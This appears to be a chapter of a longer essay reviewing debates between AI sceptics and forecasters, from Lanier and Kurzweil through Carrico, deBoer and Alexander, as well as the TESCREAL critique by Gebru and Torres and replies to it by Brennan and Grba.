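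Bender and Alexander Koller first published this argument in 2020, with a thought experiment that predicted where imitation would fail. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice. Today's chatbots can answer that question sensibly, though the comparison is a little unfair because the octopus had read only the islanders' small talk, while the chatbots' training text includes a great deal about bears. Many chatbots have also trained on images, so they no longer learn from text alone. Bender can still say that a chatbot does not know what a bear is, but she would need evidence other than bad advice.

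Her case for refusing AI in universities mixes both kinds of argument. She calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and wants anyone selling a product as AI to show that it "isn't in fact slop". A product that worked well enough would meet that demand, but it would not answer her complaint about how data workers are treated.

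## Three direct debates between critics and forecasters

Bender asks anyone selling AI to show that it isn't slop, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. Forecasters usually think their critics also have something to prove. The two sides argued about this in three long exchanges: between Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil in 2000 and 2001, between Carrico and a pseudonymous commenter in 2007, and between the essayist Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander from 2024 on.

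### Lanier and Kurzweil on software

Many of Lanier's friends in computing believed that machines would soon overtake people. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, called their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
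4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's Law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Computers will soon take over from people, perhaps around 2020, and human life afterwards will be impossible or unrecognisable.

It was only half a manifesto because the other half would have celebrated digital culture, which he loved. He asked readers to judge his practical case against the sixth belief separately from his views about consciousness. He thought people who held that belief had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

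Lanier saw no evidence that people could write the software computers would need to start designing their own successors. Hardware doubled in speed about every year and a half, but "software breaks before it bends", and programs grew slower and more bloated as the machines improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one had to run all night even though it was far faster.

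Part of the explanation is mathematical. If the time a job takes grows with the square of the amount of data, a disk that holds ten times as much creates a hundred times the work, and a processor ten times as fast needs ten times as long to finish it. Lanier added that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slowest limits the rest, and that new programs have to work with old code that is too expensive to replace. He also doubted that one quickly changing part of a system could transform the whole. For example, germs soon evolve resistance to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

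Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, complained that much of this was anecdote and frustration. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He wrote that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and by 2001, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary. That is 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But Lanier had already conceded this point by naming speech recognition as an exception to his complaint.

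Kurzweil's evidence about programmers was more relevant. Three or four people on his teams could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make a programmer 32 times as productive and multiply computing power per dollar by about a billion. His own figures therefore support Lanier's claim of a very large gap between software and hardware, and he needed something besides better programming to close it.

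Kurzweil answered that researchers would copy the human brain's methods into software. He expected them to have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and his program could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil argued that the brain's design could not be hopelessly complicated. With repetition removed, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word, and the brain builds the rest of its structure by organising itself. Software that organised itself, such as a neural network, could likewise become more complex without becoming brittle.

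Kurzweil's main plan, copying the brain region by region, is not how developers built today's language models. His remark about neural networks has held up much better. Lanier had doubted that Moore's Law would let a neural network grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Very large neural networks now write working software. In Lanier's defence, he said only that faster hardware would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the training methods behind those networks arguably count as such achievements.

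Lanier and Kurzweil also disagreed about what it would prove if a computer passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a computer and tries to tell it from a person. Lanier pointed out that a computer could also pass because the judge had become less intelligent. People were already borrowing money they didn't need, for example, in order to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them. Kurzweil replied that nobody had yet held a proper Turing test, which was true but did not answer the objection. He also complained, fairly, that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI. He wrote that a sceptic can always say the glass is half empty until computers match people in every respect.

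### Real trends and chosen points

Lanier wrote a sequel, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), after he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. He argued that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failed missions to Mars to "prove" that space exploration was ending. By the same method, a child of the 1960s could have plotted 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and gay rights, and predicted a moral singularity for about 1969.

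Lanier accepted that exponential growth happens, but he thought it was usually local and that something eventually stopped it. Dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, and a dinosaur futurist might have predicted descendants as big as the universe.

Kurzweil answered that the curves became clearer as he added more points. Each kind of technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. By then people have a strong incentive to invent a replacement. Computing had already gone through five technologies in a century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He thought the dinosaurs were a poor comparison because cheaper computing is always an advantage, whereas being larger does not always help an animal.

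This is a good defence of the curve for computing. Calculations per dollar is a definite quantity, and a critic who suspects cherry-picking can look up more machines. The defence doesn't work for the slide that Lanier found strangest, which began with the Cambrian explosion and ended with modern technology. Kurzweil repeated that argument in his reply, noting that the main animal body plans took tens of millions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. But somebody had to decide that a body plan and the Web are comparable steps, and a different choice of steps would give a different curve. A fairer test would have someone else choose the milestones without knowing what the graph was for.

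Kurzweil's account of transport has a similar weakness. He said cars and planes had stopped improving exponentially because communication was meeting many of the needs that used to require travel. This may be partly right, but if every such slowdown can be explained by saying that another technology now meets the same need, no evidence could count against his theory.

Lanier and Kurzweil each cited a historical example that counts against the other's side. Lanier cited a 1966 article in *Time*, which predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work and everyone would receive a comfortable income in the mail. Technology and productivity kept growing, but people still went to work. Kurzweil cited the biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and in 1985 thought it absurd to promise the rest in fifteen years. Sequencing the whole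 genome would take 10,000 years at a constant rate, but only fourteen if the rate doubled every year. A forecast of superintelligence has to be right both about how fast the technology will improve, which the biochemists misjudged, and about how it will change people's lives, which *Time* misjudged.

Kurzweil also corrected the dates Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 to buy hardware as powerful as a brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate by perhaps 2040 or 2050. He denied that any particular story was inevitable.

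### "Utilitarian" tries to pin Carrico down

In 2007 a reader of Carrico's blog who signed as "Utilitarian" tried to work out exactly where the two of them disagreed. In the comments on a post called "Superlative Summary", where Carrico allowed arguments of any length, Utilitarian restated Carrico's critique in ten points and answered each one.

| Carrico's position, as Utilitarian restated it | Utilitarian's response |
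|---|---|
| 1. Some superlative promises, such as immortality, are radically unlikely ever to come true | Full agreement |
| 2. Campaigning openly to end ageing is counterproductive | Uncertain. Campaigners on HIV and cancer did change research priorities |
| 3. Nanotechnology enthusiasts neglect politics | Agreement, though part of the complaint is that they don't share Carrico's politics |
| 4. Transhumanists give too little weight to mainstream scepticism | Agreement. Some have been "visibly miscalibrated for years" |
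| 5. Libertarian dogma pervades the movement | Agreement, but this is no reason for a non-libertarian to change their mind about AI |
| 6. Present problems matter more than existential risk | Disagreement. Nick Bostrom's argument for the far future is convincing |
| 7. Superintelligent AI is less likely than Utilitarian thinks | No change without new arguments, since the estimate already allows for AI's past failures |
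| 8. Singularitarians are religious cultists | Some likeness, but one could say the same of environmentalism or socialism, so the substance needs analysis |
| 9. Talk of advanced AI is a distorted worry about computer viruses | Bafflement. People who fear viruses are not afraid of an agent |
| 10. Talk of an intelligence explosion is a wish for transcendence | Disagreement. A period of rapid self-improvement need not be transcendent |

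Utilitarian argued with unusual generosity and did not defend the promises of immortality, the libertarians or the overconfident businessmen. Carrico's reading of their prose did not address the much smaller claim that remained.

In his reply, Carrico repeated that people could work on real security problems, such as computer viruses, without joining a cult. He did not object to democratic debate about risks, including existential ones, but he worried that talk of existential risk had started to resemble the politics of the "war on terror", with its demand for more police power and defence money. This is a serious point about what a warning can be used to justify, and Utilitarian did not really answer it.

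Carrico refused to say whether superintelligence was possible, or when it might arrive, until its advocates persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant. He thought people who calculated the "Robot God Odds" were really brooding about how powerful or helpless technological change made them feel.

Forecasters can meet this demand by defining intelligence as performance, as Good and Chalmers did. Carrico also didn't keep to his refusal. Later in the same reply, he compared AI that evolves from computer viruses with AI that people build on purpose, and called both scenarios "sufficiently close to zero probability" that he would not waste time deciding which was more likely. That is an estimate of feasibility, and he gave no argument for it.

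A third commenter was similarly ambivalent about numbers. After the commenter called the forecasts behind existential risk "extremely, extremely dubious", Utilitarian asked which forecasts that covered and what it meant as a probability. The commenter replied that a number would only give a false sense of precision, but then put the chance that a lone amateur could destroy the world by trying to program an AI at "a fat zero". The example came from a singularitarian mailing list, where a member had apparently said in earnest that he nearly did this one Christmas.

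Utilitarian immediately agreed that this chance was close to zero, but thought it more likely that published research could make future corporate or military projects safer. Asking for a number had been useful after all, mainly because it made the commenter specify which forecast was dubious, and the two agreed about that one.

Utilitarian also proposed a formal survey of AI researchers' estimates, like those climate scientists had used for global warming, and offered to help pay for it. Carrico did not respond to the idea. Others later ran such surveys. A survey could have tested critics' frequent claim that no serious scientist believed in superintelligence, although it could not have shown who was right about it.

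### A small chance of an enormous loss

The commenter who disliked numbers also thought that talk of existential risk invited fanaticism, and quoted a 1959 interview with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell said that when a mistake would be utterly disastrous, you should act only on what you think is probably true. His example was the burning of heretics, which might have been right if the persecutors' theology was completely true, but was wrong if there was the slightest chance that the theology was false.

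Utilitarian objected that this principle would almost always rule out political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. It would rule out donating to cancer research for the same reason.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Engineers think a dam has a 10 percent chance of failing this year, and a failure would kill 5,000 people. If you act only on what is probably true, you leave the dam alone, because it will probably hold. If you also consider the stakes, you multiply 10 percent by 5,000, get 500 expected deaths, and repair the dam.

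Russell would surely have repaired it too, because he restricted his rule to actions that would be disastrous if mistaken, and an unnecessary repair only wastes money. But suppose repairing the dam means flooding a valley, which would certainly kill 1,000 people. Since the repair would save only 500 people in expectation, Russell and Utilitarian would both leave the dam alone.

They differ when the chance is tiny and the stakes are vast. Suppose a charity can either save 5,000 lives for certain or pay for a project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people. The project saves 8,000 lives on average, so someone who multiplies chances by stakes should choose it. If the chance is one in ten million, the project saves only 800 on average, and the charity should take the certain 5,000. But nobody can tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened, so the decision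 depends on a guess.

Counting future generations makes this worse. If 10 quadrillion people might live one day, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth 10,000 lives, so almost any story about the end of the world outweighs a guaranteed benefit. Russell's persecutors could have used the same calculation to justify burning a heretic, by claiming a minute chance that it would save countless souls from hell. An opponent could reply that the burning might equally damn those souls, but that only adds another probability nobody can estimate.

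The rule of thumb that people take from Russell ignores dangers that are serious but unlikely, and the arithmetic can favor whoever imagines the largest disaster. Neither problem is very pressing if the chance of catastrophe is anything like Hubinger's 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, which matters even without counting the unborn. If the chance is zero, almost nobody would act on it. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on the probability, which Carrico would not discuss.

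Russell also defined a fanatic as someone who thinks one matter outweighs everything else. Utilitarian answered with the example of a donor who has $1 million and can save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco. The donor should give all of it to Botswana, but this doesn't mean people in San Francisco matter less. The argument is convincing for a single gift but would be less so for a whole government's budget, because the best opportunities in Botswana would run out long before the money did.

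### deBoer and Alexander on whether our time is special

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer tried to settle the matter without examining any forecast of AI. He took the rule in cosmology that our place in the universe is probably not special and applied it to time. Supposing that human beings exist for 300,000 years in all and that a person lives for 100, he put the chance that this one life overlaps with the most important period in history at 0.33 percent, though the correct figure is 0.033 percent. He also thought that people naturally overrate their own era and that technological progress had slowed since about 1970. He allowed that a special time was possible, but said the claim would need extraordinary evidence.

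In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (September 2024), Alexander corrected the decimal point and then rejected deBoer's method. He argued that the chance of an event falling within your lifetime depends on the kind of event, and that by deBoer's reasoning a nuclear near-miss was as likely in some century of the Stone Age as in the twentieth.

Alexander described three kinds. For the third he used the logarithm of economic growth, which measures proportional increases, because he thought a rise from 10 bushels of corn to 100 mattered more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. He then adopted the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity, which is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since two such changes have happened, he doubled 15 percent and got about 30 percent. The last column below shows the same doubling for all three kinds.

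| What the event is spread evenly over | Alexander's example | Share within one lifetime | Expected singularities per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Asteroid strikes | 0.033% | 0.0007 |
| People ever born | The greatest playwright | 7% | 0.14 |
| Proportional growth in technology and the economy | The greatest invention | About 15% | 0.3 |

The third row is the most sensible for a technological revolution, and deBoer's choice of the first was clearly a mistake. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 400 depending on the row chosen. If Alexander had used growth in plain dollars, two-thirds of which happened in deBoer's lifetime, he would have predicted more than one singularity per lifetime. Lanier had asked Kurzweil whether he was choosing his points to fit the curve. One could ask Alexander a similar question about his choice of measure, although he did at least explain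 it.

Alexander did not put much weight on the 30 percent himself. A baby has only a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, he wrote, but if you see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward you should forget that number immediately. DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence also allows evidence to override a low starting probability in principle, so they disagreed about how much evidence it would take. Suppose you see something that is a hundred times as likely if a singularity is coming as it is if one is not. A starting estimate of 0.033 percent should then rise to 3 percent, and a starting estimate of 30 percent should rise to 98 percent.

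### "Show me"

In 2025 deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, attacked Alexander again, along with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Leaving aside a good deal of amateur psychology and some abuse, his argument had four main steps:

1. Alexander had written a careful essay about selecting embryos, and then asked in passing whether anyone would still be growing old and taking insulin in 2070. DeBoer thought he had dropped his usual standards of evidence without noticing.
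2. People in every age have expected a great break in history, because ordinary life disappoints them and because everyone feels like the centre of events.
3. Clever people were just as sure that the Human Genome Project would transform medicine, and its results were underwhelming.
4. A real revolution is visible. Within 25 years of becoming a mass product, the car had changed the landscape of the United States. Anyone who claims as much for AI should "show me".

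The first step is a fair criticism of one sentence, though Alexander had written it as a question and had argued for his view of AI elsewhere. The second would be the genetic fallacy if deBoer meant it to show that no revolution is coming. The third is more interesting because Kurzweil had also used the Human Genome Project as evidence, but for his own side. Both were right, since sequencing went much faster than the pessimists expected but changed medicine much less than the optimists hoped. DeBoer's analogy is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions about the end of ageing, but it does little to show that AI will stop getting more capable.

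As for the fourth step, ChatGPT was less than three years old when deBoer wrote. By the standard he set for cars, AI would have until the late 2040s. He acknowledged that it was still early and that AI might yet change the world. He also supported his doubts with the failings of the chatbots of the day, such as ChatGPT's defeat at chess by a 1978 games console, but such evidence goes out of date quickly. His most useful contribution is a long footnote of forecasts that anyone can compare with events. In it, he described how AI might disappoint through lawsuits, stalled sales, cheap open models and errors that force people to check everything.

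DeBoer's accusation that his opponents simply insisted their predictions would come true doesn't fit the probabilities Alexander published in June 2026. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The remaining 25 percent is for later or never, which Alexander explains partly by the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". In his definition, he also specifies what the machine is supposed to do, which Carrico had asked for in 2007.

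The same post also gives good reason to distrust such numbers. Alexander had long put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. He then estimated a 40 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to a good pause in AI development, and noticed that this should perhaps lower his figure to 12 percent. He kept it at 20, mainly on the grounds that a pause would tend to delay the danger without removing it, but he admits he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. He also gives a 66 percent chance that the singularity has something to do with our universe being a simulation, an estimate that fits Carrico's label "Robot God Odds".

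Even so, readers could catch the problem because Alexander wrote the numbers down. If he had said only that the risk was "serious", nobody would have known that his belief in a pause had not changed his estimate of it. A single outcome cannot prove a probability wrong. Even if AGI does not arrive by 2027, Alexander's own figures made that the more likely outcome, so critics would need to check many of his forecasts to see whether things he calls 25 percent likely happen about a quarter of the time.

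### A bet on a normal economy

DeBoer wanted a prediction that could be proved wrong, so in February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy, with the bet to be settled on 14 February 2029. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quoted the offer. The economist Arnold Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer based the bet on economic statistics because he thought terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later.

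His terms were generous to Alexander. The LessWrong user zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, lists several of the conditions that all had to hold for deBoer to win:

- US unemployment is no higher than 18 percent.
- At least 68 percent of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- No official category of occupation has lost half its jobs.
- The economy, after inflation, is no more than 30 percent smaller or 35 percent larger than in February 2026.

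Zeshen would have taken deBoer's side on all of these except the one about occupations, because some categories are so small that one might easily lose half its jobs. On the forecasting site Manifold, traders in the market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* at one point gave deBoer a 61 percent chance of winning if the two men had agreed to the original terms. DeBoer was betting on a normal economy, but he needed every condition to hold. Ten independent conditions that were each 95 percent likely would all hold only about 60 percent of the time.

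The bet would have been a good test of people who expect mass unemployment within three years, but not of Alexander, because deBoer could easily win the $5,000 even if events were following Alexander's forecast. Alexander expects a delay between AI being able to do most knowledge work and AI actually doing even half of it, and he gives only a 25 percent chance that the delay will be shorter than three years. If the length of the delay is independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such a short delay is about 6 percent, and even then the disruption might come after February 2029.

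An earlier bet had better terms. In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years an AI program would correctly draw at least three of five specified complicated scenes. According to a summary of *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he claimed victory after three months, but independent judges found the pictures inadequate. Programs failed again in January 2024, and ChatGPT succeeded in June 2025. The written terms protected his opponent from a premature claim and Alexander from later disputes about whether he had won.

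### Who has to prove what

In each of these disputes, both sides treated their own expectation as the one that needed no defence. DeBoer thought the best bet was that tomorrow would be more or less like today. Kurzweil thought a century-old trend would continue unless somebody could say what would stop it. Both assumed continuity, but deBoer expected the present state of the world to continue, while Kurzweil expected its present rate of change to continue. Their forecasts for next week would barely differ. But if computing power per dollar really doubles every year, their forecasts for it thirty years out differ by a factor of a billion, and calling either assumption "normal" doesn't settle which is right.

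The critics also made more forecasts than they admitted. Carrico put the probability of deliberate AI close to zero. deBoer wrote that people in 500 years would almost certainly not regard the 2020s as a turning point. Lanier considered several ways the technology might develop and concluded that human beings would stay in control in all of them. Saying "almost certainly not" is as definite a claim as a forecaster's, and it needs more support than saying "I don't know."

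Forecasters cannot reasonably ask critics to prove that superintelligence will never come, because nobody can prove that something will never happen. They can ask which step of the argument a critic rejects, or what result would change the critic's mind. Utilitarian did roughly this by going through Carrico's case point by point. Forecasters should answer the same questions themselves, with a date where possible.

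How much people have to prove also depends on what they want others to do. Utilitarian wanted a survey, which would have been worth the money even if superintelligence was very unlikely. A world government with the power to raid computer laboratories would need a much stronger case, for the reason Russell gave: it would do great harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A company that raises money by promising superintelligence owes its investors evidence that it can build the machine. It also owes everyone else evidence that the machine would be safe, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. Critics who are sure the machine is a fantasy tend to ask only for evidence that it can be built, but if they are wrong, people will need evidence that it is safe.

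## Tracing the history of the ideas

The debaters mostly argued about whether superintelligence would arrive, while other critics ask why anyone set out to build it. The best-known answer comes from *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies descended from the eugenics movement. Torres believed in one of the seven, longtermism, for years before deciding that it was dangerous.

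### Seven ideologies and an acronym

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand because they could hardly mention anyone without a long list of affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, was close to the leading modern Cosmist, ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped found longtermism.

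The table follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | People Gebru and Torres connect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed human limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Max More |
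| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a sudden break in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Our descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
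| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than nearly anything today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper under the same title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and lists the evidence they used: the writings of leading figures, journalists' findings about projects and money, and existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous effective altruist donor.

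These payments are good evidence that people in the movement helped to create the companies, but weaker evidence of what the donors believed, since an investor may simply expect a return. Some of the links are also less direct than they appear. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

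### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 until 1979. Gebru and Torres call this movement the first wave of eugenics. The second wave began late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within a single generation. Its supporters generally wanted to leave the choice to individuals.

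Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as the main example of the second wave of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres adds that philosophers describe voluntary enhancement as "liberal eugenics", and suspects that a liberal programme would be illiberal in practice. If eugenics means any attempt to improve people's inherited traits, transhumanists who favour genetic enhancement are eugenicists. But most people associate eugenics with forced sterilisation, and fitting this definition does not show that transhumanists want that.

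Gebru and Torres also argue, citing documents, that the old prejudices have survived. In a 1996 message to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children than others. Other members of the Extropian list worried that the press would call them neo-eugenicists.

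This evidence is damning about particular people, but it cannot show how common their views are. Torres says in the conversation with Gebru that such attitudes "pop up everywhere" once you start looking for them, but people tend to get that impression whenever they search only for examples that support their case. A fairer method would compare a random sample of messages from these forums with one from, say, an economics forum of the same period.

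Some critics have extended the charge. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an account of the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, records a claim that all concerns about alignment ultimately come from eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save does not really include Black people. The evidence about Bostrom is too narrow to support the first claim, since a person can worry about losing control of a machine without having any view about heredity.

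### An engineering argument that does not need the history

Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, contains the core of the argument:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe by testing it for the job they built it to do.
2. AGI has no particular job, because its builders want it to do almost anything.
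3. So nobody can properly test AGI for safety.
4. So researchers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes.

These steps don't involve eugenics. Gebru and Torres use it to explain why so many people pursue an engineering goal that Gebru and Torres consider bad. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what makes a good research goal, and recommends specific aims and varied approaches. A reader could therefore reject everything Gebru and Torres write about Huxley and still accept their advice.

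The third step is overstated. Testers can check whether a general system will help somebody make a nerve agent, even though they can never list all its other uses. Those unlisted uses mean a general system will always carry more untested risk than a program that only reads X-rays. That is a good reason to limit what general systems may do, but a weaker reason not to build them.

Gebru and Torres also cite harms that the pursuit of AGI, a machine meant to do everything, has already caused. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. Yet the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages, while Lesan's specialized system translated them well.

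### Brennan on people who disagree

The most detailed reply is the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

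Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist, for example, may find the arguments about AI risk convincing without wanting to become posthuman. *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, makes the same complaint and calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept".

Torres's own definitions give Brennan some support. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the first definition, any two TESCREALists share at least one ideology, because each endorses at least four of the seven. Under the second, someone who is both a Cosmist and an Extropian counts, as does someone who is both a Rationalist and an effective altruist, even if the two people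 share no ideology.

Torres acknowledges that the bundle contains both "doomers" and "accelerationists", and attributes the split to different estimates of the chance that AGI kills everyone. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the label does not predict whether someone wants to stop AI or speed it up. Andreessen accepted the label and put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Brennan also disputes that the bundle is dangerous. Torres fears that people who expect a vast future paradise will sacrifice the living to reach it. Brennan answers that philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive today as well as work on the far future. Brennan adds that longtermism could even make someone more concerned about the climate. If climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction,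 as Toby Ord estimates, a longtermist should seriously consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists think other risks are larger, so they do not campaign for a ban. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

That last remark goes too far. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2019 that people evaluating an action could ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. Someone who accepts this will choose different charities from someone who doesn't, even if they agree on all the facts. Brennan is right that a person who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to worry without longtermism.

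Brennan then criticizes Torres's politics, citing Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation and pointing out that premature babies depend on technology to survive. This is a fair challenge to Torres, but it does not bear on the history. Brennan never discusses the paper's central historical claim, the descent from eugenics.

### From the Eugenics Society to DeepMind

The steps below trace the idea that people should deliberately create something more capable than present human beings. They come from the 2023 conversation and from Globaia's timeline. In the conversation, Gebru calls the link between eugenics and AGI "direct". She was thinking mainly of Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI with Cassio Pennachin in 2007.

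| Step | What connects the two | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Galton's eugenics to Huxley, 1957 | Huxley wrote of controlling "the mechanisms of heredity", and soon led the Eugenics Society | Influence |
| Huxley to the Extropians, 1988 | The hope of surpassing the human species, and the word "transhumanism" | Similarity only |
| The Extropians to Goertzel | Goertzel took part in the movement and later said that he wanted "transhuman AGI" | Influence |
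| Goertzel and Shane Legg | Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the 2007 book | Contact, but the term passed from Legg to Goertzel |
| Legg to DeepMind, 2010 | Legg co-founded the company, whose explicit goal was AGI | Influence |
| The Singularity Summit to DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, another founder, secured Thiel's investment after the 2010 summit | Influence on funding |

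The charge of eugenics depends on the second step, which is the weak one. The timeline has a 31-year gap between Huxley's essay and the Extropy Institute, and it includes no letter or footnote from the 1980s in which Max More credited Huxley. Such a document would show influence rather than just similarity. The same people keep reappearing from 1988 onwards, so the Extropians' influence on the AI companies is much easier to believe than Huxley's.

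The idea also changed over time. Galton wanted to control who had children. Huxley hoped that the whole species would transcend itself. The Extropians wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements without government interference. Goertzel wanted to build a machine, which has no heredity to control. By then, only a high regard for intelligence and a wish to produce more of it remained, and neither was unique to eugenicists.

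The goal of AGI has other sources. In 1955, before Huxley's essay appeared, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's roots. Removing one of an idea's several sources may change very little, and somebody would probably still have founded a company like DeepMind if Huxley had never written about transhumanism. Without the Singularity Summit, though, DeepMind's founders might have struggled to find the money.

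### Grba's wider family tree

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), which reappeared online in February 2026, surveys AI speculation and follows this other branch. John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. I. J. Good revived it in the 1960s, and by the end of the 1980s Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge had developed it into the singularity. Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, thinks science fiction helped throughout by making some ideas attractive to engineers, whether or not those ideas were sound.

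Grba describes a "techno-utopian complex" rather than using the acronym. Its three parts are transhumanism, the utilitarian view that people should maximise total wellbeing across all time, and a strong form of longtermism. This is more useful than a list of seven movements in one respect, because a researcher could ask people whether they hold each belief without working out which groups they belong to.

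Grba is strongest when he reads a text closely for what it leaves out. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. A peaceful, sustainable and fair society that stopped inventing things would therefore fall in the same category as nuclear annihilation. Many people would be glad to live in such a society, and researchers who adopt the definition could easily overlook them.

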